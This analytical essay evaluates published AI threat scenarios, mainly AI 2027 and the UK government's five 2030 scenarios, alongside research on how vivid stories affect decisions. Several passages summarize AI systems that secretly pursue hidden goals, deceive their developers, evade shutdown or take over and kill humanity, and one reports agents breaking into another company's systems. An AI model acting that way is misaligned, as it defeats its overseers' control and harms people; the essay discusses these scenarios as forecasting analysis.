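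The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, ratings of their impact fell by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

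Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each person one of four readings. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's emotional account of the near future, and another was a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Beliefs changed little after any of the readings, and Field found no significant difference between the readings' effects. One participant dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

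A live audience's views shifted somewhat more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people surveyed before and after an evening at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. They had chosen to attend and were already very worried, and the study had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how a scenario would affect a typical official.

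Stories can also help people notice risks they would have missed. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without a story, three types accounted for 79 per cent of the answers. The answers' *Shannon entropy*, which is higher when they are spread more evenly across the types, was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 after reading one and 3.70 after reading and discussing one. Those values are equivalent to dividing the answers evenly among about five, eight and thirteen types. The study doesn't show that the additional harms were likely or serious, but a regulator looking for routes to a blackout that it has missed would want a longer list to check.

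*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. The other experiment, which is the closest to the grid example, had 894 people and used a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

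The table gives the differences in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Topic | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Reading an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
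| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means the average person who wrote about the satellite attack supported protection more strongly than about 70 per cent of those who read the expert's story. Writing made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it had a much larger effect on support for satellite policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also measured support differently in the second experiment, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

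People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than those who knew a lot, whose support hardly changed. So a vivid scenario about the power grid would probably affect a new energy minister more than the regulator's engineers. The minister needs the help more, but is also less able to spot a mistake in the scenario.

### The case for emotional impact: *The Day After*

Officials can't act on a scenario they haven't read or can't remember. Szpunar and Schacter cite an earlier experiment in which people remembered the details of emotional imagined events better than those of neutral ones. An engineer who remembers that the third region in the scenario had nobody to send may check the staff rota a year later. Emotion can also get a low-priority problem onto a crowded agenda.

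The best-documented example is probably *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys a small Kansas town. About 100 million people watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. In a memo to the presidential adviser Edwin Meese more than two weeks earlier, Hopkins (1983), a White House aide, called the film "powerful" and said it could significantly affect public opinion. President Reagan had already seen it by then. In his diary, as quoted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

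The film got officials' attention, but its effect on policy is disputed. David Craig, a media scholar, subtitled his book on the film *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*, according to ABC 17 News. Yet Craig told GBH (2023), a Boston broadcaster, that the film caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion, which already strongly favoured nuclear disarmament. Reagan concluded in his diary entry that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* cites this as evidence that the film confirmed what he already believed.

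Viewers could draw opposite conclusions partly because the film concentrated on the consequences of war. GBH reports that the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had started the war, and that the film-makers refused. After watching the film, someone who thought that weapons prevent war could want more of them, while a supporter of a nuclear freeze could want fewer. Judged by the five tests, the film had enormous emotional impact but little causal specificity, so it gave officials a strong reason to act without helping them choose between the main options.

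Opinion polls about policy may also have missed some of the film's effects. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people had nuclear war more on their minds and had changed their estimates of how likely it was. They were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared among people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the public argument about the film mattered too. This also makes it hard to separate the film's effect from that of other news in the same weeks.

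### Misplaced priorities and fatigue

The survey also found that after the broadcast, people thought their own chances of surviving a nuclear war were lower, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to prevent one. They still intended to do more, but an official who feels powerless may stop reading. Repeated frightening scenarios could plausibly make this worse, particularly if the predicted disasters don't happen. However, none of these experiments followed readers through a long series of AI warnings. A scenario author can reduce the danger by showing at least one point where the reader's decision changes the outcome.

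A story can also lead officials to spend too much on the threat it describes. Suppose the regulator's board reads about the nurse and raises its estimate of the attack's probability from 8.4 to 20 per cent, although nobody has found a new route to the blackout. That is above the 15 per cent threshold for choosing manual operation over the spare equipment, so the board switches to manual operation and pays the extra £30 million. At the original 8.4 per cent, the extra protection is worth £16.8 million (8.4 per cent of £200 million), so the switch has an expected loss of about £13 million.

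Critics of AI catastrophe stories worry about the same problem on a larger scale, because attention to extinction might leave less attention for harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two claims: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that hype draws effort away from present harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, and many people who warn about extinction also want AI companies regulated now.

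Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that readers can worry about one AI threat without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that these findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Regulators have fixed budgets, and an agency that assigns its only AI specialist to blackouts has nobody left to work on biased software.

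### When a scenario affects what it describes

A widely read scenario can also change events. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word story written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Fortune*, AI has displaced huge numbers of white-collar workers, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38 per cent. Citrini said the story was not a prediction.

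On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. Small (2026) reports in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 per cent, that IBM lost 13 per cent, and that many of the companies named in the memo fell sharply. DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the memo the main reason for the selling. Other financial media mostly blamed a dispute over President Trump's tariffs. A columnist at TheStreet Pro agreed that the tariffs had hurt but thought fears about AI did more damage. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously called the fall perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

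The memo probably contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown by how much. Investors were already nervous about AI, which had set off several earlier sell-offs. None of these articles compares the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out, which would be a better test. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

The episode shows that a scenario can itself cause the events chosen as signposts for it. If an investor had chosen a sharp fall in software shares as a sign that the Citrini scenario was coming true, they would have seen one the next day. But the fall was partly a reaction to the memo and was not evidence that AI had replaced any workers. A signpost closer to the supposed cause, such as a rise in unemployment among office workers by a certain date, would have been much harder for the memo to set off.

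Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues observe that models of how quickly AI could advance have a growing effect on expectations and investment. If investors who expect rapid progress pay for more computing power, progress may speed up, and a forecast of rapid progress will look more accurate than if nobody had read it.

A warning can make the threat it describes less likely. Suppose the regulator publishes the grid scenario, and the utilities respond by repairing flaws until the chance that an attacker finds a usable one falls from 70 to 35 per cent. The probability of the whole chain then falls from 8.4 to 4.2 per cent. Manual operation breaks even at 4 per cent, so it would barely be worth buying even if the alternative were to do nothing. If a few years then pass without an attack, a successful warning could look like a false alarm, so the regulator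 should record whether its estimate assumes that the utilities have read the scenario.

### Three checks on vividness

An author can make three checks before giving a vivid scenario to decision-makers. Each addresses a problem found in the experiments, but nobody seems to have tested the checks on officials with a real budget.

The author can first retell the scenario in plain prose to see whether it still leads readers to the same decision. A plain version of the grid scenario might read: "Attackers use a public AI model to find a flaw that a utility has not repaired. Its staff miss the intrusion, three regions lose control of their systems, and restoring power takes days because too few engineers can work by hand." The author can then randomly assign colleagues to read this version or the vivid one, and ask both groups which option they would buy.

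If the groups choose differently, the author should ask why. Suppose readers of the vivid version keep mentioning the hospital. The £2 billion loss estimate may have left out deaths and damage in hospitals, in which case the plain version should include them too. If the estimate already includes them, those readers are counting the same loss twice, and the regulator should follow the choice of those who read the plain version.

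The author can then write an equally vivid rival story that favours a different option. A cheerful story in which no attack happens isn't enough. For example, influenza could keep the trained engineers at home while the same nurse waits for replacement control equipment that nobody bought. A board that has read both stories can't choose simply by asking which option would have helped the nurse, because the answer differs between them.

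Goodwin and colleagues' results suggest that each official should write down how much damage the first scenario would do before opening the second, and that half the officials should start with the rival scenario. They should also keep the likelihood estimates in front of them. In another experiment, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales figures made worse production decisions than people who had only the figures. Those given scenarios tended to focus on whichever one matched the latest figure.

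The last check is to present the options before the story. The regulator's officials would first see the costs of manual operation and the spares, what each should prevent, and the probabilities at which the choice changes. They would privately write down a provisional choice and an estimate of the attack's likelihood, then read the scenario and answer again. Emotion would still affect the decision, but it would be connected to something they can do. Putting the facts next to the story also has some support. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk.

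People sometimes defend a choice because they have already written it down, so the officials should know they can change their minds. Anyone who does should name the fact that persuaded them. "I hadn't realised that all three regions rely on the same contractor" is a good reason to look at the estimates again. If an official switches from the spares to manual operation and can mention only the nurse, the regulator should still buy the spares.

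## Checking AI 2027 against the five tests

AI 2027 suits these tests because it provides calculations alongside the story and makes predictions for specific dates, some of which have now passed. It is also among the most vivid AI scenarios, so the checks on vividness apply to it.

### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the future month by month from mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the group's drafts to make them more engaging.

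AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its American competitors and DeepCent, China's leading company. By March 2027 it has AI systems that program better than its best engineers, and each generation helps build the next. In the autumn, its safety staff find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The news leaks, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

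In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Later systems win people's trust, build a robot economy, and kill humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular outcome, until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. The first ending it reached became the race, and it added the slowdown to also show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says that the scenario is not a recommendation.

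### The year in the title

Most of the authors expected all this later than 2027, despite the title. When they published, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2028, and co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

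The year in AI 2027's title was the *mode* of its forecast, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent and 2029 10 per cent, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance that the event happens before 2030 is only 45 per cent, so the median is 2030 or later. The median is later than the mode because a project can run many years late but can't finish before it starts.

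A footnote on the front page explained this from the start. Even so, Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later before publication, and by then it was "too late to rewrite the whole thing", according to a comment under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. A critic argued for later dates in the discussion of *My AI predictions for 2027*, and one of the authors replied that they all agreed. In November 2025 the group added a note to the front page to prevent further misunderstanding.

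Writing a story one likely step at a time creates a similar problem. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compares it to an image in which each pixel has a 51 per cent chance of being black. The most likely single image is completely black, but nearly every image you could get is about half white. By the conjunction rule, the exact story is very improbable even if each step was well chosen. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says the group tried to choose the most likely outcome for the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details it knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals.

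To compare a threat with a break-even probability, a reader needs the chance that the event happens by a given date, and the most likely year doesn't provide that. AI 2027 does give its probabilities, but in a supplement that far fewer people have probably read.

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview about the scenario. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. A video about the scenario later drew millions of views. In June 2025, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, in the British magazine Prospect, described it as a "choose your own adventure" story.

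AI 2027 also reached officials close to the decisions it describes, which few threat scenarios have done. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who is otherwise critical of it in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, notes that Vice President JD Vance says he has read it. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate.

### Internal coherence

The way AI 2027 was written probably helped here. Each month starts from the one before, and players in the exercises could notice when an actor behaved oddly. The two endings also share their premises, so a reader can see what follows from the committee's choice.

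The weakest premise is OpenBrain's lead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months, rather than the three to nine in the scenario. The premise wasn't a contradiction when the group wrote the story, but the smaller gap makes the slowdown ending harder to reach. A company nine months ahead can pause for three and still be first, while a company one month ahead would lose its lead unless somebody made its rivals pause too.

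In the slowdown ending, people lose their jobs to AI but generous payments keep them content. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts also doubts this part of the story. He thinks mass unemployment would cause so much unrest that voters would demand that the AI companies be shut down. He may be wrong about the politics, but the scenario needs a reason why this doesn't happen. Neither problem makes the story impossible.

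### Causal specificity and the timeline model

A reader on the newsletter Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, summarizes its central argument. AI companies may build "superhuman coders" within a few years. Without AI's help, people might then need about five more years to build AI that can do all AI research. In the scenario, the coders cut this to months, and the resulting AI researchers build AI far more capable than themselves.

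Each step in this chain has a named actor and mechanism. The main barrier would be a shortage of computing power, because faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to run. In a passage preserved on an archive page titled *AI 2027*, Alexander responds that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers. He attributes about half of AI's growth since 2020 to better methods, so if methods improved ten times faster, overall progress would be about five times faster even with no extra computing power. His argument depends on that tenfold speedup, and nobody had observed anything close to it when he wrote.

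The most detailed criticism concerns the first link, the date when superhuman coders arrive. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the computer code behind that date. The critique concentrates on a method that extrapolates METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, in this case with an 80 per cent success rate. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimated when it would reach the level of a superhuman coder, which Lifland set at ten years of human work.

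The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of their probability to steady doubling and another 40 per cent to doubling that speeds up. In the second case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI systems can initially do tasks that take 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, because the formula for that date doesn't include the starting point.

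If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings but only eight months. At a steady 4.5 months each, those extra doublings would take more than 13 years. A Reddit user made the same change to the starting point in the group's simulation, which also includes slower curves. The user found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

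The 10 per cent figure was also a guess, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away instead of 37. titotal found the arguments for the curve weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this would make past progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

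thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepts that point and agrees that the model needed more uncertainty. But he replies that the authors never meant the curve to apply to nanoseconds, because AI that can only do such tiny tasks can't speed up research. He also thinks nonsensical results are acceptable once a model reaches the point of runaway growth. This answers the nanosecond test fairly well. It doesn't justify the 10 per cent, which affects the forecast even from the correct starting point.

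The authors offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Their full reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, admits "a few outright errors". After they addressed the problems that titotal and another critic found, and with Lifland's settings, this method's median date for superhuman coders moved from August 2027 to November 2029. They still disagree with most of the criticisms and argue that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, calls the curve suspect but defends acting on imperfect models.

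The story depends less on the model than the model's critics and many readers assumed. Kokotajlo has explained that the group first chose 2027 because it was his median estimate at the time, based on several arguments and a crude early calculation. The group developed the published models and the story side by side. Correcting the model therefore doesn't refute the story, but the model also supported the story less than its graphs suggested.

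A 27-month delay matters more for some decisions than for others. A government that needs three years to set up an inspection agency should start immediately under either date. A company deciding whether to pause this year might choose differently depending on the date.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

The group graded its own predictions by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. Its main estimate was that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, so at that pace the events predicted for that month would happen after about 32 months, in late 2027, and those predicted for December 2027 in mid-2029. Because the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

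The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. The group deserves some credit for leading with the lowest of the three figures.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
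| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| 80% time horizon in coding | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two results because the graph that the group originally shared contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical path from the group's April 2025 model but well below the line on that graph. Anyone who used the graph as a signpost would have concluded that the scenario was running late, although it was on time according to the model.

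The signposts for software and computer use were also less clear than they look, because each had a date and a number but no stated method of measurement. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, gave Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80 per cent on the software test in August, while the group used 74.5 per cent for the same model. The higher kind of score comes from letting a model try many times and keeping its best attempt. The review also reported that an AI agent had reached 70 per cent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, on 3 October, against a prediction of 65 per cent for August. But the agent took a revised version of the test, on which one older model scored 36 per cent, compared with 28 per cent on the original.

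Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The group admits that some were easy because they were already true when it published.

The most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was well behind the scenario. Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own grading put it at 17 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point, and that the speedup had grown about as fast as the group expected. The evidence was poor in any case. A METR trial found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower, while Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

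### Outside reviews

An independent observer in Germany has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 he rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. He rated another 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable, so he gave no real verdict on 22 of the 53. He noticed that the risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. For example, Agent-2 has severe hacking abilities in early 2027 in the scenario, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws on its own.

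*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the scenario with events. In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic described Mythos's abilities as a by-product of general improvement. OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself in the story, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos. The Pentagon signed a contract with a leading AI company, as predicted, but later declared the company a supply-chain risk.

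Some of these matches are loose. For example, FutureSearch compares the Pentagon's action against Anthropic with a passage in which individual safety sympathisers lose their jobs inside OpenBrain. Readers will find many matches if they can decide afterwards what counts as one, and FutureSearch admits that it's hard to grade a story. FutureSearch also isn't fully independent, because its forecasters contributed to the original timeline forecast. However, their contribution was the most cautious, and after finding these parallels they moved their median for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031. They also noted that little of the large role the story gives China had materialised.

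### Whether the early successes favour the scenario

Early correct predictions are weak evidence for a scenario if people who reject it expected the same events. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that even a "hardcore skeptic" would probably not have made a much larger error about mid-2025. Another commenter, who more or less accepts that label, says his technical expectations differ significantly from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when Agent-2 lets AI research continue without people. Most of the 2025 predictions therefore do little to distinguish the scenario from skeptics' views.

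Asterisk's essay gives stronger evidence for this. Its writers included three who worked on AI 2027 and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop where they tried and failed to find a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed. They all expected AI to beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, and none would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

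A partial reply comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. So a forecast of rapid progress did stand out from what most people expected, though not from the views of the scenario's best-informed critics. Lifland also disputes that the two camps will agree until very powerful AI arrives. He expects evidence before then, but worries that people will miss it because no single result will be decisive.

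### The 2026 predictions and the forecasts of November 2026

A full grading of 2026 has to wait until the year ends, but the group named several measures to watch. In the scenario, by the end of 2026, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company earns $55 billion a year. Under one typical path from the original model, AI would also succeed 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks of about three working weeks.

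The financial predictions did well in the first months. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and that the leading companies' valuations were close to the $1 trillion it depicted for April 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the result on research speed in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They start from a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. From this they calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will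 be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts show how far the group's views have moved.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do virtually everything people can | Median of 2028 |
| Later in 2025 | The same | Median of 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Median of late 2029 |
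| April 2026 | The same | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

Several of these changes had clear reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the horizon needed to replace programmers from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to replacing programmers, and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

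The November result is better evidence about the scenario than anything in the 2025 grading, because it concerns the part that sceptics expected to fail. If AI is already speeding up its own development this much, the scenario deserves a considerably higher probability than it did in April 2025. But the estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80 per cent of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

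The result also counts against the group's model. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an effect this large by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. The 2025 story has so far described this development better than the improved model meant to correct it. That may be luck, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the model's next date.

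### Decision-relevance

AI 2027 passes Carpenter and colleagues' test for a counterfactual because its endings diverge at a single committee vote. The endings differ in three choices. The committee can keep using a model that may be deceiving its developers or restrict it, and it can leave the investigation to the company's own staff or bring in outsiders. It can also let AI systems reason in a more efficient form that people can't read, or require readable reasoning. Alexander hoped that researchers who one day debate whether to require readable reasoning would remember the scenario.

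These are real options for the head of an AI company or a president, and for their advisers. The scenario is much less useful to other readers. The electricity regulator would learn that AI systems may become good hackers, but not whether to buy spare equipment or train engineers.

AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* also agree on a good deal of policy. Both support independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons or data centres. These look like robust options because people with opposite expectations favour them, but that also means a government could adopt them without believing AI 2027.

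The scenario's probability matters when deciding whether to pause AI development. In November, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, ideally across the whole industry and then through an international agreement, which the group had described in a later scenario, AI 2040. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research next year has a strong reason to agree, but anyone who expects real-world bottlenecks to slow everything down could reasonably refuse, because on that view a pause would have large downsides and prevent little harm.

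It's hard to find a decision that anyone has traced to the scenario. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. But the hearing was about attacks by AI agents, and focused mostly on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators were divided over whether slowing down would give China the lead. OpenBrain's committee faces the same dilemma in the scenario, but senators hardly needed the scenario to think of it. The scenario probably helped Kokotajlo get senators to listen, and his past at OpenAI would have helped too.

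### Emotional impact

*Checking in on AI-2027* describes AI 2027 as the first thing that "viscerally conveyed" to its author how urgent the danger might be. FutureSearch recommends it only to readers with strong nerves. Marcus says parts of it remind him of a thriller, and quotes a passage about a troubled president who wonders whether the AIs are really on his side.

This vividness gave a technical argument a very large audience. It also attached a strong feeling to a year that most of the authors thought was too early. A reader who remembered only the title and the race ending would have come away more worried about 2027 than the authors were. The November forecasts have narrowed that gap, but readers in April 2025 couldn't have known they would.

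AI 2027 does take some precautions. Its slowdown ending shows that people's choices could still change the outcome, and it also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But both endings assume that AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, so an equally gripping account of slow, ordinary progress would have been a good companion.

### A verdict on each test

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
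|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Mostly passes | Each period follows from the last, but OpenBrain's lead was too large and the public accepts mass job losses too easily. |
| Causal specificity | Partly passes | The chain from coding to research to superintelligence is clear. The original timeline model contained errors, and its accelerating curve had little support. |
| Decision-relevance | Passes for a few readers | The endings turn on choices that AI companies and presidents could face. Most other officials would learn little about their own options. |
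| Falsifiable signposts | Passes | The authors made dated, numerical predictions and graded them. Most of those for 2025 could not separate believers from sceptics, but the speed of AI research can. |
| Emotional impact | Strong, but poorly matched to the odds at publication | The story reached a huge audience, and its title drew attention to a year earlier than most of the authors expected. |

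## Checking other published AI scenarios

AI 2027 passes the test of signposts because it lays out a single path with dates. Most other well-known accounts of AI's future are less specific. The six below range from a slow spread of useful tools to a gradual loss of human control, and include two sets of alternative futures and a plan proposed for governments to adopt.

### The UK government's five scenarios

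In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, which it built by combining six uncertain factors. The scenarios differ first in how quickly AI improves.

In two of the scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, companies use AI widely but don't let it do much on its own. The economy gains little, junior staff are the main ones to lose work, and defences against AI-assisted attacks generally keep up. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. This benefits many countries and companies, but also criminals. AI systems run weeks-long hacking campaigns, and hostile groups disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

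In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most work that a person could do remotely. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to check who is complying. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and employers replace staff outright. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

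In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029, and the United States and China are in an arms race. During training, the leading American system picked up goals that it conceals from its operators, and it now controls critical systems.

The set is well designed for comparison. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same score for AI capability, and so do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. An official can therefore see how much outcomes depend on who has access to AI, or on what employers do with it.

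The office deliberately left likelihoods and new British policy out of its five scenarios. Without new policy, no British official makes a decision in any of them, so readers can't see where a decision would have changed the outcome.

The scenarios are weakest on signposts, the measurements that would show which future is approaching. The office tells departments to work these out for themselves. The stories include dated events, such as a fall in the value of AI companies, but the main ones happen in 2028 or later. Because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, hardly any event could show that the set as a whole is wrong.

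Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. A proof that eluded them for so long probably needed new insights, so it makes the two slower scenarios, in which AI is still limited at producing such insights in 2030, less likely. It doesn't rule them out, because they allow AI to outperform experts wherever a computer can check the answer, and the office's glossary counts parts of mathematics among those fields. The office published no probabilities that it could now revise.

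### How departments have used the UK scenarios

The office says that departments across government used its first set of scenarios and regularly ask for them, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. It gives one detailed example, from the Department of Health and Social Care.

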